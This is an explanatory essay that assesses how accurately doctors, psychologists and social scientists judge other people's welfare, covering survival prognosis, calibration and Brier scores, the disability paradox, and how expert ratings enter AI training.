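# When Professional Experience Fails to Calibrate Judgments of Other People's Welfare

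## What it means to judge another person's welfare well

Doctors, nurses, psychologists and disability assessors judge other people's welfare as part of their work. Welfare here means how well a life goes for the person living it, including survival, pain, quality of life and getting what one wants. Hospitals and benefit offices act on these judgments partly because they assume that years of practice make the judgments accurate. Practice sometimes does, but on some questions experienced professionals do no better than junior colleagues or people with no training. To identify those questions, we first need to define a good judgment.

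In 2022 a 60-year-old man entered a French intensive care unit with a traumatic brain injury. A rehabilitation physician there estimated how far each such patient would recover, and a weekly ethics meeting then decided which treatments to withhold. The team ruled out resuscitation, dialysis and turning him face down to help his breathing. He survived, and two years later he was taking out his tractor and using his chainsaw, and he described himself as happy, considering what he had been through. Dakeng, Antoine and colleagues (2026) interviewed him and eight other former patients for *I'm Happy, Considering What I've Been Through*. Another of the patients, a 68-year-old woman for whom the same unit had ruled out intensive neurological care, said, "Now I can't do anything anymore."

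We can't tell whether the physician was right about these two, because the article does not give the individual forecasts. Even with the forecasts, the question would be ambiguous. The physician might have been right about whether the man would recover and wrong about whether he would be happy, without knowing whether he would have wanted the treatments that the team ruled out.

### An event, a felt state or a choice

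Predictions of death, recovery or a return to work are the easiest to score because anyone can check later whether the event happened. But a team that expects a patient to die may withhold treatment and so help cause the death, a risk that Dakeng and colleagues raise for brain injury in particular.

Pain and quality of life are felt states. The World Health Organization defines quality of life as "an individual's perception of their position in life", so the main evidence is self-report, though whether self-report should settle the question is disputed. An observer can know a patient's disabilities without knowing how the patient feels. Two of the women whom Dakeng and colleagues interviewed had recovered to about the same degree, and neither could drive any longer. One accepted this, while the other called herself a prisoner in her home.

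Whether someone would want a treatment is a question about a choice, and researchers can't put it to an unconscious patient. They give hypothetical cases to people who can still answer, then ask a relative or other surrogate to guess what those people said. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time. Several studies found doctors less accurate than surrogates.

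A single conversation can mix all of these. In June 2020 Michael Hickson, a 46-year-old man with quadriplegia and a brain injury, was in intensive care in Austin, Texas, with Covid-19 and pneumonia. His wife, Melissa, recorded a doctor explaining why the hospital would stop treating him, and WHYY's *One man’s COVID-19 death raises the worst fears of many people* (2020) describes the recording. When the doctor discussed Hickson's quality of life, he said "he doesn't have much of one", which is a claim about a felt state. He later said Hickson would not survive being put on a more powerful ventilator, which is a forecast of an event. As for the choice, Melissa Hickson says nobody asked her husband whether he wanted treatment.

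Hickson died on June 11, after the hospital had moved him to hospice care. The hospital's chief medical officer gives a different account of the decision: Hickson had sepsis and failing organs, a medical team concluded that he could not survive further treatment, his court-appointed guardian agreed, and the doctor on the tape had misused the phrase "quality of life". If that account is correct, whether the decision was justified depends on the survival forecast. But even an accurate forecast would not justify the decision if it rested on the doctor's view of Hickson's life. Devan Stahl, an ethicist who heard the tape but did not work on the case, similarly said that whether a treatment works has nothing to do with the patient's quality of life.

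The doctor and the wife were both making proxy judgments, which are estimates of one person's state or wishes by somebody else. Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*, distinguish asking proxies to answer as the patient would from asking them for their own view of the patient's life. US and European drug regulators often assume that proxies answer only as the patient would, according to *Informal carers’ perception on perspective taking when reporting as proxies* (2026). But a nurse may believe that a patient would call his life good and privately think it miserable. The patient's own answer can disprove only the nurse's belief about what he would say.

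### Calibration, discrimination and agreement

A professional who gives probabilities is well calibrated if those probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Of the cases given a 70% chance of some outcome, for example, about 70% should have that outcome. Doctors can be well calibrated. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked cancer specialists to estimate, for each of 102 patients with incurable cancer, how long the worst-off 10% of similar patients would live. 10% of the patients died sooner than their doctor's estimate.

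Discrimination is the ability to rank cases correctly, regardless of the exact numbers the judge assigns to them. Researchers often measure it with the c-statistic, also called the area under the curve (AUC). *Perioperative risk scores* (2024) defines this as the probability that a randomly selected patient who had the outcome received a higher predicted risk than one who did not have it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

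A judge can be good at ranking people but poorly calibrated, and this matters in practice. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which other researchers had tested on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The formulas ranked patients about equally well, with c-statistics of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overstated the risk. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more, they would treat 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 using QRISK2 and 206 using NICE Framingham.

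Agreement is a separate property, the degree to which raters give the same answer to the same case. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI-written replies to mental health prompts. Their intraclass correlation (roughly, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies) was between 0.087 and 0.295, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. Low agreement is a warning because raters who contradict each other about a matter of fact cannot all be right. High agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since people who trained in the same place may share the same mistake. Agreement between a patient and a proxy needs separate care because, as *Agreement between older adult patient and caregiver proxy symptom reports* notes, the two are not independent observers of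 the same information. The patient reports their own experience, while the proxy reports from the outside.

### A perfect ranking with a bad score

The Brier score puts calibration and discrimination into one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* (2021) gives it as

$$B = \frac{(p_1 - y_1)^2 + (p_2 - y_2)^2 + \dots + (p_n - y_n)^2}{n}$$

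where $n$ is the number of cases, $p_1$ is the probability stated for the first case, and $y_1$ is 1 if the outcome happened in that case and 0 if it did not, and so on for the rest. Lower is better: 0 is perfect and 1 is as wrong as possible. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. (Glenn Brier's original version from 1950 also counts the gap for the outcome's not happening, which doubles every score, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.)

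In an invented group of 100 people with serious injuries, 80 call their life good some years later and 20 do not. Beforehand, a professional and a layperson each estimated every person's chance of calling their life good. The last row of the table applies the base rate, which is how common the outcome is in the whole group.

| Judge | Estimates | c-statistic | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 50% for the 80, 10% for the 20 | 1 | 0.202 |
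| Layperson | 75% for everyone | 0.5 | 0.1625 |
| Base rate | 80% for everyone | 0.5 | 0.16 |

For the professional, each of the 80 adds $(0.5-1)^2 = 0.25$ and each of the 20 adds $(0.1-0)^2 = 0.01$, for a total of 20.2, or 0.202 per person. For the layperson, each of the 80 adds 0.0625 and each of the 20 adds 0.5625, for a total of 16.25. The professional ranked every pair correctly but still scores worse than the layperson, who could not tell the patients apart.

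The professional can tell who will be content but badly underestimates how many people will be, with an average estimate of 42% when the true figure was 80%. The layperson gets the proportion nearly right but can't tell which people will be content. Assigning the base rate to everyone gets the proportion exactly right but also doesn't distinguish between individuals.

We can see this by splitting the score into three parts. The first is 0.16, the score for giving everyone the base rate. The second is a penalty for miscalibration, which is added. To calculate it, we group people by the estimate they received, square the gap between each group's estimate and its actual rate, and average over people. The third is a credit for discrimination, which is subtracted. It is the average squared gap between each group's actual rate and the base rate. The professional gets $0.16 + 0.202 - 0.16 = 0.202$,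 and the layperson gets $0.16 + 0.0025 - 0 = 0.1625$. The professional's credit is as large as possible, but the penalty is larger. A rule that replaced the professional's 50% and 10% with 100% and 0% would improve the score from 0.202 to a perfect 0, whereas no such rule could bring the layperson's score below 0.16.

Which judge is more useful depends on the decision. If a hospital offered a demanding treatment only to patients with at least a 60% chance of a life they will call good, the professional's estimates would lead it to turn away all 100 patients, including the 80 who would have been content, while the layperson's would lead it to turn away nobody. But if the hospital had only 80 places and wanted to give them to those 80 people, the professional would identify all of them, while the layperson would have to choose at random and would get about 64 right.

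Predictions based on real base rates can also be hard to beat. Shalowitz and colleagues used American survey data to build a crude rule, which predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise does not. The rule uses nothing about the particular patient's values. In the scenarios where they could test it, the rule matched the patient's choice 78.5% of the time, while surrogates, most of whom presumably knew the patient well, matched it 78.4% of the time. Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledge that those scenarios were probably easier than average, but they were equally easy for the rule and the surrogates.

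### What a study can compare

Most research on professional judgment compares experts' judgments with the actual outcome, with laypeople's judgments, or with those of less experienced experts. Readers often mistake a result from one of these comparisons for a result from another.

Many well-known studies compare experts' judgments only with the outcome, not with laypeople's judgments. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (2022) covers 1,833 people with incurable cancer. When doctors and nurses agreed on a joint prediction of whether a patient would live for days, weeks or months, they were right 61.9% of the time. That figure helps in deciding how much to rely on such a prediction, but it doesn't show whether a patient's daughter would have been right more or less often. White, Reid and colleagues (2016) reviewed 42 studies of clinicians' survival estimates in *A Systematic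 Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care*. They found no subgroup of clinicians that was clearly the most accurate, but their review included no laypeople. Without that comparison, evidence that experts are often wrong doesn't show that their expertise is worthless.

Testing whether professional training improves these judgments requires a comparison group of people without the training who judge the same cases. Even then, the study tests the combined effect of training and information about the patient. A doctor has the patient's chart as well as training, while a relative who hasn't seen the chart may have known the patient for forty years.

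Comparing experienced professionals with beginners comes closest to measuring what years of practice add. *The simple observational critical care studies* had students, nurses and physicians predict, within three hours of a patient's admission to intensive care, whether the patient would die. All three groups distinguished patients who died from those who survived moderately well, with no statistically significant difference between the groups. But a study like this compares different people at one moment rather than following anyone through a career.

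Occasionally one study does all three. In *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers*, Carneiro, Crozatti and colleagues (2022) asked all three groups to estimate the chance that each of 118 patients in a São Paulo intensive care unit would survive their hospital stay (or, for a random half, die during it). The c-statistic was 0.63 for relatives and other surrogates, 0.82 for residents and 0.81 for senior physicians. The doctors were also well calibrated, while the surrogates were not; many gave a 100% chance of survival. The doctors clearly beat laypeople, but the seniors, typically twelve years out of medical school, did no better than the residents, most of whom had less than two years. There were only five senior physicians, so the study could have missed a modest benefit of experience. Death in hospital is also about as favorable a target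 for doctors as there is, because the outcome is known soon and nobody disputes it.

### How expert ratings enter AI systems

AI developers use human judgments of this kind both to train their systems and to test them. In the standard method, as Jafari and colleagues describe it, people compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and use its predictions to train the first model to give answers that people would rate highly. Other methods skip the reward model and train on the preferences directly. Developers also use human labels to train safety classifiers, which sort text into safe and unsafe, and many benchmarks score models against human ratings, which they treat as correct. For medical or psychological questions, developers may have people with professional credentials grade the answers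 or write the grading criteria. A few such experts can have a lot of influence, since around 1,000 well-chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialized task. When raters disagree, developers usually average their scores. They seldom have an outcome to check the ratings against. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study rated replies to prompts that the researchers had made up, so there was no user whose later life could show which psychiatrist had judged best.

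## Predicting survival, mental health and public well-being

Researchers have checked doctors' predictions of survival since at least 1972, when the psychiatrist Colin Murray Parkes compared predictions for cancer patients with how long the patients lived. The predictions were often wrong and usually too optimistic. Researchers have also scored judgments about mental health, which are harder to check, and forecasts of a whole country's life satisfaction, although few people make precise ones.

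### How long dying patients live

In *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) studied people who entered five hospice programs in Chicago in 1996. As soon as a hospice reported a new patient, the researchers telephoned the referring doctor and asked how long the patient had to live. The doctors gave their best guess, which was not necessarily what they had told the patient. 343 doctors made predictions for 468 patients, half of whom died within 24 days.

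A prediction counted as accurate if the patient's survival was within about a third of it, so a prediction of 30 days was accurate if the patient lived between 20 and 40 days. By that standard, 20% of the predictions were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic. Allowing errors of up to a factor of two raised the share of accurate predictions to only 34%.

Christakis and Lamont also report that doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3. This figure is the average of each patient's predicted survival divided by their actual survival, so a few patients who die very soon can raise it far above the typical error. Suppose a doctor predicts 60 days for each of three patients, who live for 2, 50 and 60 days. The ratios are 30, 1.2 and 1, and their average is 10.7, although two of the three predictions were close. Medians give a better idea of the usual error. For the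 326 cancer patients in the Chicago study, the median prediction was 77 days and the median survival was 24, so the doctors were too optimistic by a factor of about three.

Other doctors have predicted survival more accurately. *A systematic review of physicians' survival predictions in terminally ill cancer patients* (Glare, Virik and colleagues, 2003) pooled 1,563 predictions from eight British, Italian and American studies, including the one from Chicago. The median prediction was 42 days and the median survival was 29. A quarter of the predictions were correct to within a week and 61% to within four weeks. Errors of four weeks or more were over twice as likely to be overestimates as underestimates.

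These doctors discriminated fairly well but were poorly calibrated. They were much better at ranking patients by survival than at predicting the number of days each would live. The rank correlation between predicted and actual survival was 0.60, which means roughly that in a random pair of patients, the one with the longer prediction would outlive the other about 71% of the time. However, predictions of more than six months had no predictive value.

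In a commentary on the Chicago study, Parkes remarked that the doctors would have been marginally more accurate if all their predictions had been halved. But the size of the error varies a lot between places. In one of the eight studies that Glare and colleagues pooled, the median prediction was 56 days and the median survival was 14, so halving would have helped. In another, the median prediction was 81 days and the median survival was 120, so halving would have made the predictions worse. A correction fitted to one group of doctors therefore can't be assumed to work for another.

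It isn't clear that doctors have improved since. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2019, includes a Japanese study of 2,036 patients under palliative care teams, who specialize in relieving symptoms of serious illness. By nearly the same standard as in Chicago, 35% of predictions were accurate and 45% were too long, and the rank correlation was 0.69. The review also lists an American hospital study of 222 patients in which the c-statistic for survival to 30 days was 0.58, not much better than chance. *Timely community palliative and end-of-life care*, which covers both older and newer studies, reports no visible improvement over time, despite advances in diagnosis and medical education.

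### Asking for a chance instead of a date

Doctors and nurses seem to predict survival considerably better when researchers ask them for probabilities. White and colleagues reviewed more than 12,000 predictions and sorted the studies by the kind of answer clinicians gave. When clinicians chose from a list such as "days", "weeks" or "months", they were right between 23% and 78% of the time, depending on the study. In three other studies, clinicians estimated the chance that a patient would survive six months, and the c-statistics were between 0.74 and 0.78.

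Those figures alone don't show that probabilities are more accurate, because a c-statistic measures only ranking, and the doctors who named a number of days also ranked patients reasonably well. A fairer test is to ask the same people for both a probability and a survival time. One study in the review did this with doctors and nurses, and their probabilities were more accurate than their survival times at every time point from one day to six months. However, the researchers counted a probability as correct if it was at least 70% for a patient who lived or at most 30% for one who died, which is easier to get right than a survival time.

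*The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, the study of 1,833 people with incurable cancer described earlier, provides better evidence. Doctors and nurses at 27 sites in England and Wales separately estimated each patient's chance of surviving for various periods. The table compares their average estimates with the share of patients who survived. The last column gives the Brier score for using that share as every patient's chance of survival, although nobody could have known it beforehand.

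| Period | Doctors' average estimate | Nurses' average estimate | Patients who survived | Doctors' Brier score | Nurses' Brier score | Base rate's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 83.2% | 84.5% | 86.3% | 0.070 | 0.071 | 0.118 |
| 30 days | 58.2% | 59.8% | 60.3% | 0.169 | 0.192 | 0.239 |
| 60 days | 43.1% | 45.0% | 43.2% | 0.183 | 0.201 | 0.245 |

The averages are almost exactly right and don't show the Chicago doctors' optimism. Accurate averages don't establish calibration at every level, since doctors who were too hopeful about some patients and too gloomy about others could produce the same figures. But the Brier scores show that the estimates contained information about individual patients. Both groups scored better than a base rate calculated from those same patients, and the doctors did somewhat better than the nurses at 30 and 60 days.

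The same clinicians, judging the same patients, did much worse when they had to choose a narrow range of survival times, usually a week or two wide, and were right only about a third of the time. When doctors predicted that a patient would die within a week, they were right 77% of the time, but they made this prediction for only 94 of the 251 patients who did die within the week. So a family told that a patient has only days to live can generally believe it, but not being told this is little reassurance.

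Two smaller studies fit this pattern. Stockler and colleagues asked Australian cancer specialists how long half of all patients similar to theirs would live, and exactly half of the specialists' own patients lived at least that long. In a British study from 1990, *Can the Spitzer Quality of Life Index help to reduce prognostic uncertainty*, doctors and nurses expected 41% of their cancer patients to die within a year, and 38% did, but the predictions were wrong for roughly 23% of individual patients. According to the study, a health authority could still have used the predictions to plan how many services it would need.

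Asking about a chance, or about a hundred similar patients, may prompt a doctor to think about how such patients usually fare. But the studies also differed in who made the predictions, so the wording of the question may not explain all of the improvement. In the study in England and Wales, 86% of the doctors and 98% of the nurses worked in palliative care, and about two thirds of them had known the patient for less than a week. The Chicago doctors came from many specialties and had known their patients for three years on average. To measure how much of the improvement comes from the question, a study would need to give the different questions to the same kinds of doctors and score the answers in the same way.

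Doctors' prognoses look less accurate than they are when judged by answers to a widely used question: "Would you be surprised if this patient died within the next 12 months?" Of the patients whose death would not have surprised the clinician, about 37% died within the year, according to a pooled estimate that *Timely community palliative and end-of-life care* cites as evidence of inaccurate prognosis. But a doctor could reasonably be unsurprised by the death of someone who had a 40% chance of dying, so the answer isn't a prediction that the patient will die. White and colleagues left studies that used this question out of their review because clinicians answering it don't give a survival time or a probability.

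### Whether experienced doctors do better

Christakis and Lamont found that most of the characteristics they examined in the Chicago doctors made no difference to the accuracy of predictions, but experience did. After adjusting for the doctors' other characteristics and for those of the patients, they found that the quarter of doctors with the most practice experience had 63% lower odds than the other doctors of making an over-optimistic prediction rather than an accurate one, and 78% lower odds of making an over-pessimistic one.

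Applying those odds to the study's overall mix of predictions raises the share of accurate ones from 20% to about 42%. An advantage that large should be easy to see, but an unadjusted comparison by years in practice found no important difference. Neither the number of similar patients the doctors had treated in the past year nor the number they had referred to a hospice mattered. Other factors may have hidden the advantage. For example, the experienced doctors may have known their patients for longer, which the study linked to greater error. But a benefit that appears only after adjustment for about a dozen other factors needs support from other studies.

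That support is weak. Seventeen of the studies in White and colleagues' review compared different kinds of clinicians but did not identify a clear group of experts. An Italian study found that more experienced cancer specialists made better predictions, but it included only four doctors. Studies of surgeons and of radiation oncologists (who treat cancer with radiation) found no difference by experience. In another study, junior doctors and nurses were more accurate than senior doctors.

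The negative findings are not strong either, because many of these studies have very few judges, even when they have many patients. *Validation of a Predictive Model for Survival in Patients With Advanced Cancer* notes that the predictions for 739 patients came from only six radiation oncologists. With so few doctors, the result for experience can depend on whether one senior doctor happens to be a good forecaster. The evidence is compatible with a modest benefit of experience, but it gives a hospital little reason to assume that its most senior doctor has the best estimate.

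Christakis and Lamont also found that doctors who knew their patients better made worse predictions. They suggest that doctors with less contact may be less personally invested in the outcome. In a commentary printed with the study, Julia Smith, the medical director of a hospice in Rochester, New York, describes treating a woman in her sixties for advanced breast cancer. When the woman came into hospital with bleeding in her stomach, Smith said nothing about resuscitation because she was optimistic that the bleeding could be reversed and did not want to scare her. That night the woman went into shock, and doctors put her on a ventilator in intensive care. Her husband was devastated and angry. Smith writes that her own desire to be optimistic prolonged the woman's dying.

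The figures don't fit very well with the plausible idea that attachment makes doctors too hopeful. Christakis and Lamont report that each additional year a doctor had known a patient raised the odds of an overly *pessimistic* prediction by 12%. Recent examination was also associated with pessimism, perhaps because doctors had examined some patients in response to a crisis and then underestimated how many would pull through. White and colleagues' review also includes a larger British study in which the length of the relationship had no effect on accuracy, and nurses who had assessed a patient within the past day did better than those who had not. The case for asking a doctor who doesn't know the patient is therefore weaker than the Chicago study suggests.

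### Doctors and relatives on the same patients

None of this shows whether an untrained person would have predicted survival just as well. In the São Paulo study described earlier, doctors predicted it much better than relatives did. Doctors also did better in an older, larger American study, but by a smaller margin.

In *Prevalence of and Factors Related to Discordance About Prognosis* (2016), Douglas White, Ernecoff and colleagues recruited 229 relatives and other surrogates of 174 patients in four intensive care units in San Francisco. The patients could not make their own decisions and had a high risk of dying. On a patient's fifth day on a ventilator, a doctor marked the patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay on a scale from 0% to 100%, assuming the plan of care stayed the same. Within an hour, the surrogate answered the same question without seeing the doctor's answer.

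Forty-three percent of the patients died. Doctors predicted survival more accurately than surrogates did (c-statistics of 0.83 and 0.74), and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The surrogates still did much better than random guessing.

About 80% of the surrogates said they had already talked with a doctor about the prognosis, so some of their accuracy may have come from what the doctor told them. The doctors also had an advantage, since 88% of the deaths followed the withdrawal of life support, which a doctor's own pessimism may have prompted. The c-statistic doesn't measure whether either group's percentages were too high or too low.

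The interviews also showed that some relatives did not treat the question as a request for a forecast. Of the 71 surrogates interviewed who were more hopeful than the doctor, 34 said they needed to stay optimistic, either because they thought it would help the patient or because it protected them from distress. 24 believed that the patient had strengths the doctor didn't know about, and 19 gave religious reasons. A daughter who says 90% because she thinks hope will help her father may privately expect something lower. Some of the gap between relatives' and doctors' estimates may therefore come from relatives trying to help the patient or protect themselves, even though their knowledge of the patient makes them a natural comparison group for doctors.

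Together with the São Paulo results, this is good evidence that medical training and access to medical information help people predict whether a critically ill patient will survive. The evidence that further years of practice help is much weaker.

### Mental health

Psychologists have a larger body of research on experience. Spengler, White and colleagues (2009), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, combined 75 studies in which 4,607 clinicians made judgments about mental health or related matters, such as a diagnosis, the likely course of a disorder, the right treatment or a client's personality. Clinicians with more education or clinical experience were more accurate, by a standardized difference of d = 0.12.

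This means that the more experienced clinicians scored 0.12 standard deviations higher on average, where a standard deviation measures how much clinicians' scores typically vary. If we picked a more experienced and a less experienced clinician at random, the more experienced one would be more accurate about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if experience made no difference. In research published from 1997 to 2010, which covered another 6,685 clinicians, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations, or about 55 times in 100.

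Spengler and colleagues describe their result as an increase in accuracy of almost 13%, which sounds more impressive than d = 0.12. The figure probably comes from a common way of presenting small effects, which converts d = 0.12 into success rates of 47% for one group and 53% for the other. The second rate is about 13% higher than the first, but the difference is only six percentage points. On average, a client who chose a therapist for their long experience would gain very little accuracy.

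The 0.12 doesn't show that training in psychology is nearly useless. It combines education with years of practice, and many of the studies compared people who were all some way into their careers, or at least their training. One study instead compared people who had no clinical experience with people who had a lot, and found a difference of 1.71. With a difference that large, the experienced person would be more accurate about 89 times in 100. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single study whose result is among the most extreme of the 75, but it fits the idea that people learn most of what they will learn early on. The survival studies suggest something similar, since doctors outdo relatives but senior doctors don't reliably outdo junior ones.

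A later suicide attempt or return to hospital can show that a forecast was wrong. But the correct answer for a diagnosis or choice of treatment may itself be another expert's opinion, in which case a higher score partly means closer agreement with that expert. The average of 0.12 is therefore weaker evidence about predicting clients' lives than the term "judgment accuracy" might suggest.

Clinicians' confidence, like their experience, is a weak guide to which of them is right. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies in which 1,485 clinicians rated how sure they were of their judgments. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.15, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in confidence account for about 2% of the differences in accuracy, and the more confident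 of two clinicians would be the more accurate one about 55 times in 100.

Miller and colleagues present this as fairly good news, because earlier writers had assumed that clinicians' confidence was an even poorer guide to their accuracy. They also found signs that journals had favored small studies with weak or negative results, which would mean that the true relationship between confidence and accuracy is somewhat stronger. Even so, someone choosing between two psychologists' opinions should give very little weight to which of them sounds surer. The relationship was weakest when clinicians made repeated judgments, which they do all the time in their ordinary work.

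### Judgment and statistical rules

Psychologists have long compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical rules. Such a rule takes a few facts about a person, gives each a fixed weight based on past cases, and adds them up, so two people with the same facts always get the same prediction. Paul Meehl reviewed 20 comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* and concluded that the rules led to better decisions than people did. Several later reviews, including one of 136 studies, have generally supported this conclusion, although the size of the advantage varies considerably from study to study.

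Predictions of survival in advanced cancer seem at first to be an exception. Glare and colleagues used detailed data on 981 patients from two Italian studies to test how much of the variation in survival different predictors explained. They used the logarithm of survival time so that a few very long survivals would not dominate. The doctors' estimates explained 51%. A statistical model that could draw on 15 facts about the patient, including loss of appetite, breathlessness, steroid use and ability to carry out daily activities, explained 35%. The two together explained 54%, barely more than the doctors' estimates alone.

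The doctors had noticed most of what the model measured and much else. They had examined the patients, while the model had only written records. The doctors' advantage held for both sicker and healthier patients, though all predictions were better for the sicker ones.

But the researchers calculated the 51% by fitting a line relating the doctors' estimates to actual survival. A fitted line removes any general tendency to predict too long a life, so the 51% does not show that the doctors' stated numbers were accurate. In effect, the better predictor was a statistical rule whose only input was the doctor's opinion. This result is easier to reconcile with Meehl's conclusion than it first appears, because an experienced observer can pick up useful information about a patient and still be bad at converting it into a number, which a rule does well.

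Doctors and researchers have drawn different practical conclusions from this. In his 2000 commentary, Parkes wanted doctors to "stop guessing" and use short scoring systems based on symptoms and physical ability. Three years later, Glare and colleagues wanted models that include the doctor's own prediction. Some evidence suggests that combining a doctor's judgment with a scoring system helps. White and colleagues describe two studies of palliative care doctors. The correlation between predicted and actual survival was 0.62 in the first study, where doctors relied on judgment alone, and 0.74 in the second, where they also had a scoring system. However, survival may have been easier to predict for the patients in the second study.

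The conclusion of *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* is closer to that of Glare and colleagues than to that of Parkes. The researchers had collected the clinicians' predictions mainly to test several prognostic scores against them, and they concluded that any new method of prognosis should still be tested against clinicians. Given the figures in the table above, that seems right, because a new method that beats only the base rate hasn't yet been shown to be able to replace a palliative care doctor.

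### Forecasting a whole population

During the Covid-19 pandemic, social scientists made many predictions about the welfare of millions of people. In *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists’ Judgments*, Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023) collected 719 statements that psychological scientists had made in the media about how people and society would change. The scientists often spoke outside their own fields, and they justified their predictions with intuition, rules of thumb and analogies.

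In the spring of 2020, the researchers asked 717 scientists and 394 American laypeople to predict how various things would change, then compared the answers with data from six months and a year later. According to PsyPost's *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists accuracy in predicting societal change*, one group of 401 scientists answered on a scale from a fall of 50% or more to a rise of 50% or more. The researchers could reliably score predictions on topics including life satisfaction, depression, political polarization and trust. On average, the scientists did about as well as chance and no better than the laypeople. Those who considered themselves experts on a topic were no more accurate about it.

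Six months later, the researchers asked 270 scientists and 411 laypeople how the same things *had* changed. The scientists were still at chance. By then they had lived through the changes, so the difficulty of predicting the future can't be the whole explanation. Finding out whether average life satisfaction has gone up or down takes a survey, so someone can't learn it by talking to worried friends and reading the news every day. Laypeople are in the same position, but in another part of the project, people expected psychological scientists to predict changes in individuals and society better than most other scientists, politicians and nonscientists would.

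A quick estimate may be an unfair test of social scientists, who work with data. Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023) gave them a better chance in two forecasting tournaments, reported in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change*. The topics included life satisfaction, political polarization, racial bias and the emotional tone of social media posts, and teams could choose which to forecast, according to a UCLA Anderson Review brief on the project. Each team received past data on its topic and forecast monthly figures for the coming year. The first tournament had 86 teams. The second, six months later, had 120 and let teams update their forecasts with new data.

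Even so, the scientists were on average no more accurate than simple statistical methods, such as using the historical average, assuming the figure would not change, or extending a straight line through the past data. They were also no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public.

The tournaments show that an organization could have averaged the public's forecasts, or drawn a straight line on a chart, and expected to do about as well as if it had hired a typical team of social scientists. They don't show that a typical member of the public forecasts as well as a typical team. In an average, guesses that are too high partly cancel guesses that are too low, so the average is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts.

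Forecasters can look much more skilled when they are compared with a weaker opponent. In *Human judgement forecasting tournaments*, a small study of public health staff in England during the pandemic, most participants beat an imaginary rational person who had no information. The median participant's Brier score was 27% better than that person's in the first tournament, which had 17 participants, and 40% better in the second, which had nine. That is an achievement, but a person with no information is easier to beat than a forecast that repeats last month's figure. The study also found little connection between participants' performance in the two tournaments, so it would have been hard to identify the best forecasters in advance.

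In Grossmann and colleagues' tournaments, teams of social scientists were more accurate if they had scientific expertise in the topic, came from several disciplines, used simpler models and based their forecasts on past data. The researchers didn't assign methods to the teams, so we can't be sure that switching to a simpler model would improve a team's forecasts, since better forecasters may prefer simple models.

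The finding about expertise seems to contradict Hutcherson and colleagues, who found no benefit. But their scientists rated their own expertise and chose answers from a scale, while Grossmann and colleagues' teams had past data and had to forecast monthly figures. Expertise may have helped the teams because they had data to apply it to. A researcher who has studied life satisfaction for years may be better than an outsider at telling a lasting trend in those data from a temporary bump.

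## What professionals expect of life with a disability

Many people with serious disabilities say their lives are good, although to most outsiders they seem to lead undesirable lives. This contrast is called the disability paradox. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Stroke survivors give similar answers about their health. In an earlier study described in *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, more than 70% of them rated their health as good or excellent, although most still had some disability.

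The paradox concerns outsiders in general, not doctors in particular. Nearly half of those with moderate to serious disabilities did not call their quality of life good, so the paradox doesn't mean that every disabled person is content. Researchers have asked professionals whether they share the outsiders' view, but several well-known surveys had no lay comparison group.

### Imagining a spinal cord injury

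In *Quality of life following spinal cord injury*, Gerhart, Koziol-McLain and colleagues (1994) surveyed 153 emergency nurses, technicians and doctors at three American trauma centers, who imagined having a severe spinal cord injury. The researchers compared the staff's answers with those that 128 people with injuries high on the spinal cord had given in earlier research.

Only 18% of the staff imagined they would be glad to be alive with such an injury, while 92% of the injured people were glad. Only 17% of the staff expected an average or better quality of life, while 86% of the injured people reported one. If they were injured, 22% of the staff would want nothing done to keep them alive, and 23% would want only pain relief.

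No laypeople took part, so the survey can't show whether emergency work had made the staff more pessimistic than other people. The staff were also answering a question about themselves. A nurse whose greatest passion is rock climbing might expect to be miserable after such an injury and still believe that most of her patients will adapt.

The injured people who answered had survived and were willing to talk to researchers, so they may have been happier than injured people in general. But this could explain the whole gap only if the true share who were glad to be alive was as low as 18%. For that, about four in five injured people would have to be missing from the sample, and none of them could be glad to be alive.

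These figures are evidence about calibration at most. Nobody asked the staff which patients would be content, so we don't know how well they could discriminate. One natural method, ranking patients by the severity of the injury, would probably work badly. In the *Australian arm of the International Spinal Cord Injury (Aus-InSCI) Community Survey*, people had more health problems and more trouble with daily activities if their injury affected all four limbs or was complete (no feeling or movement at the lowest part of the spinal cord). But they did not rate their overall quality of life lower than people with less severe injuries.

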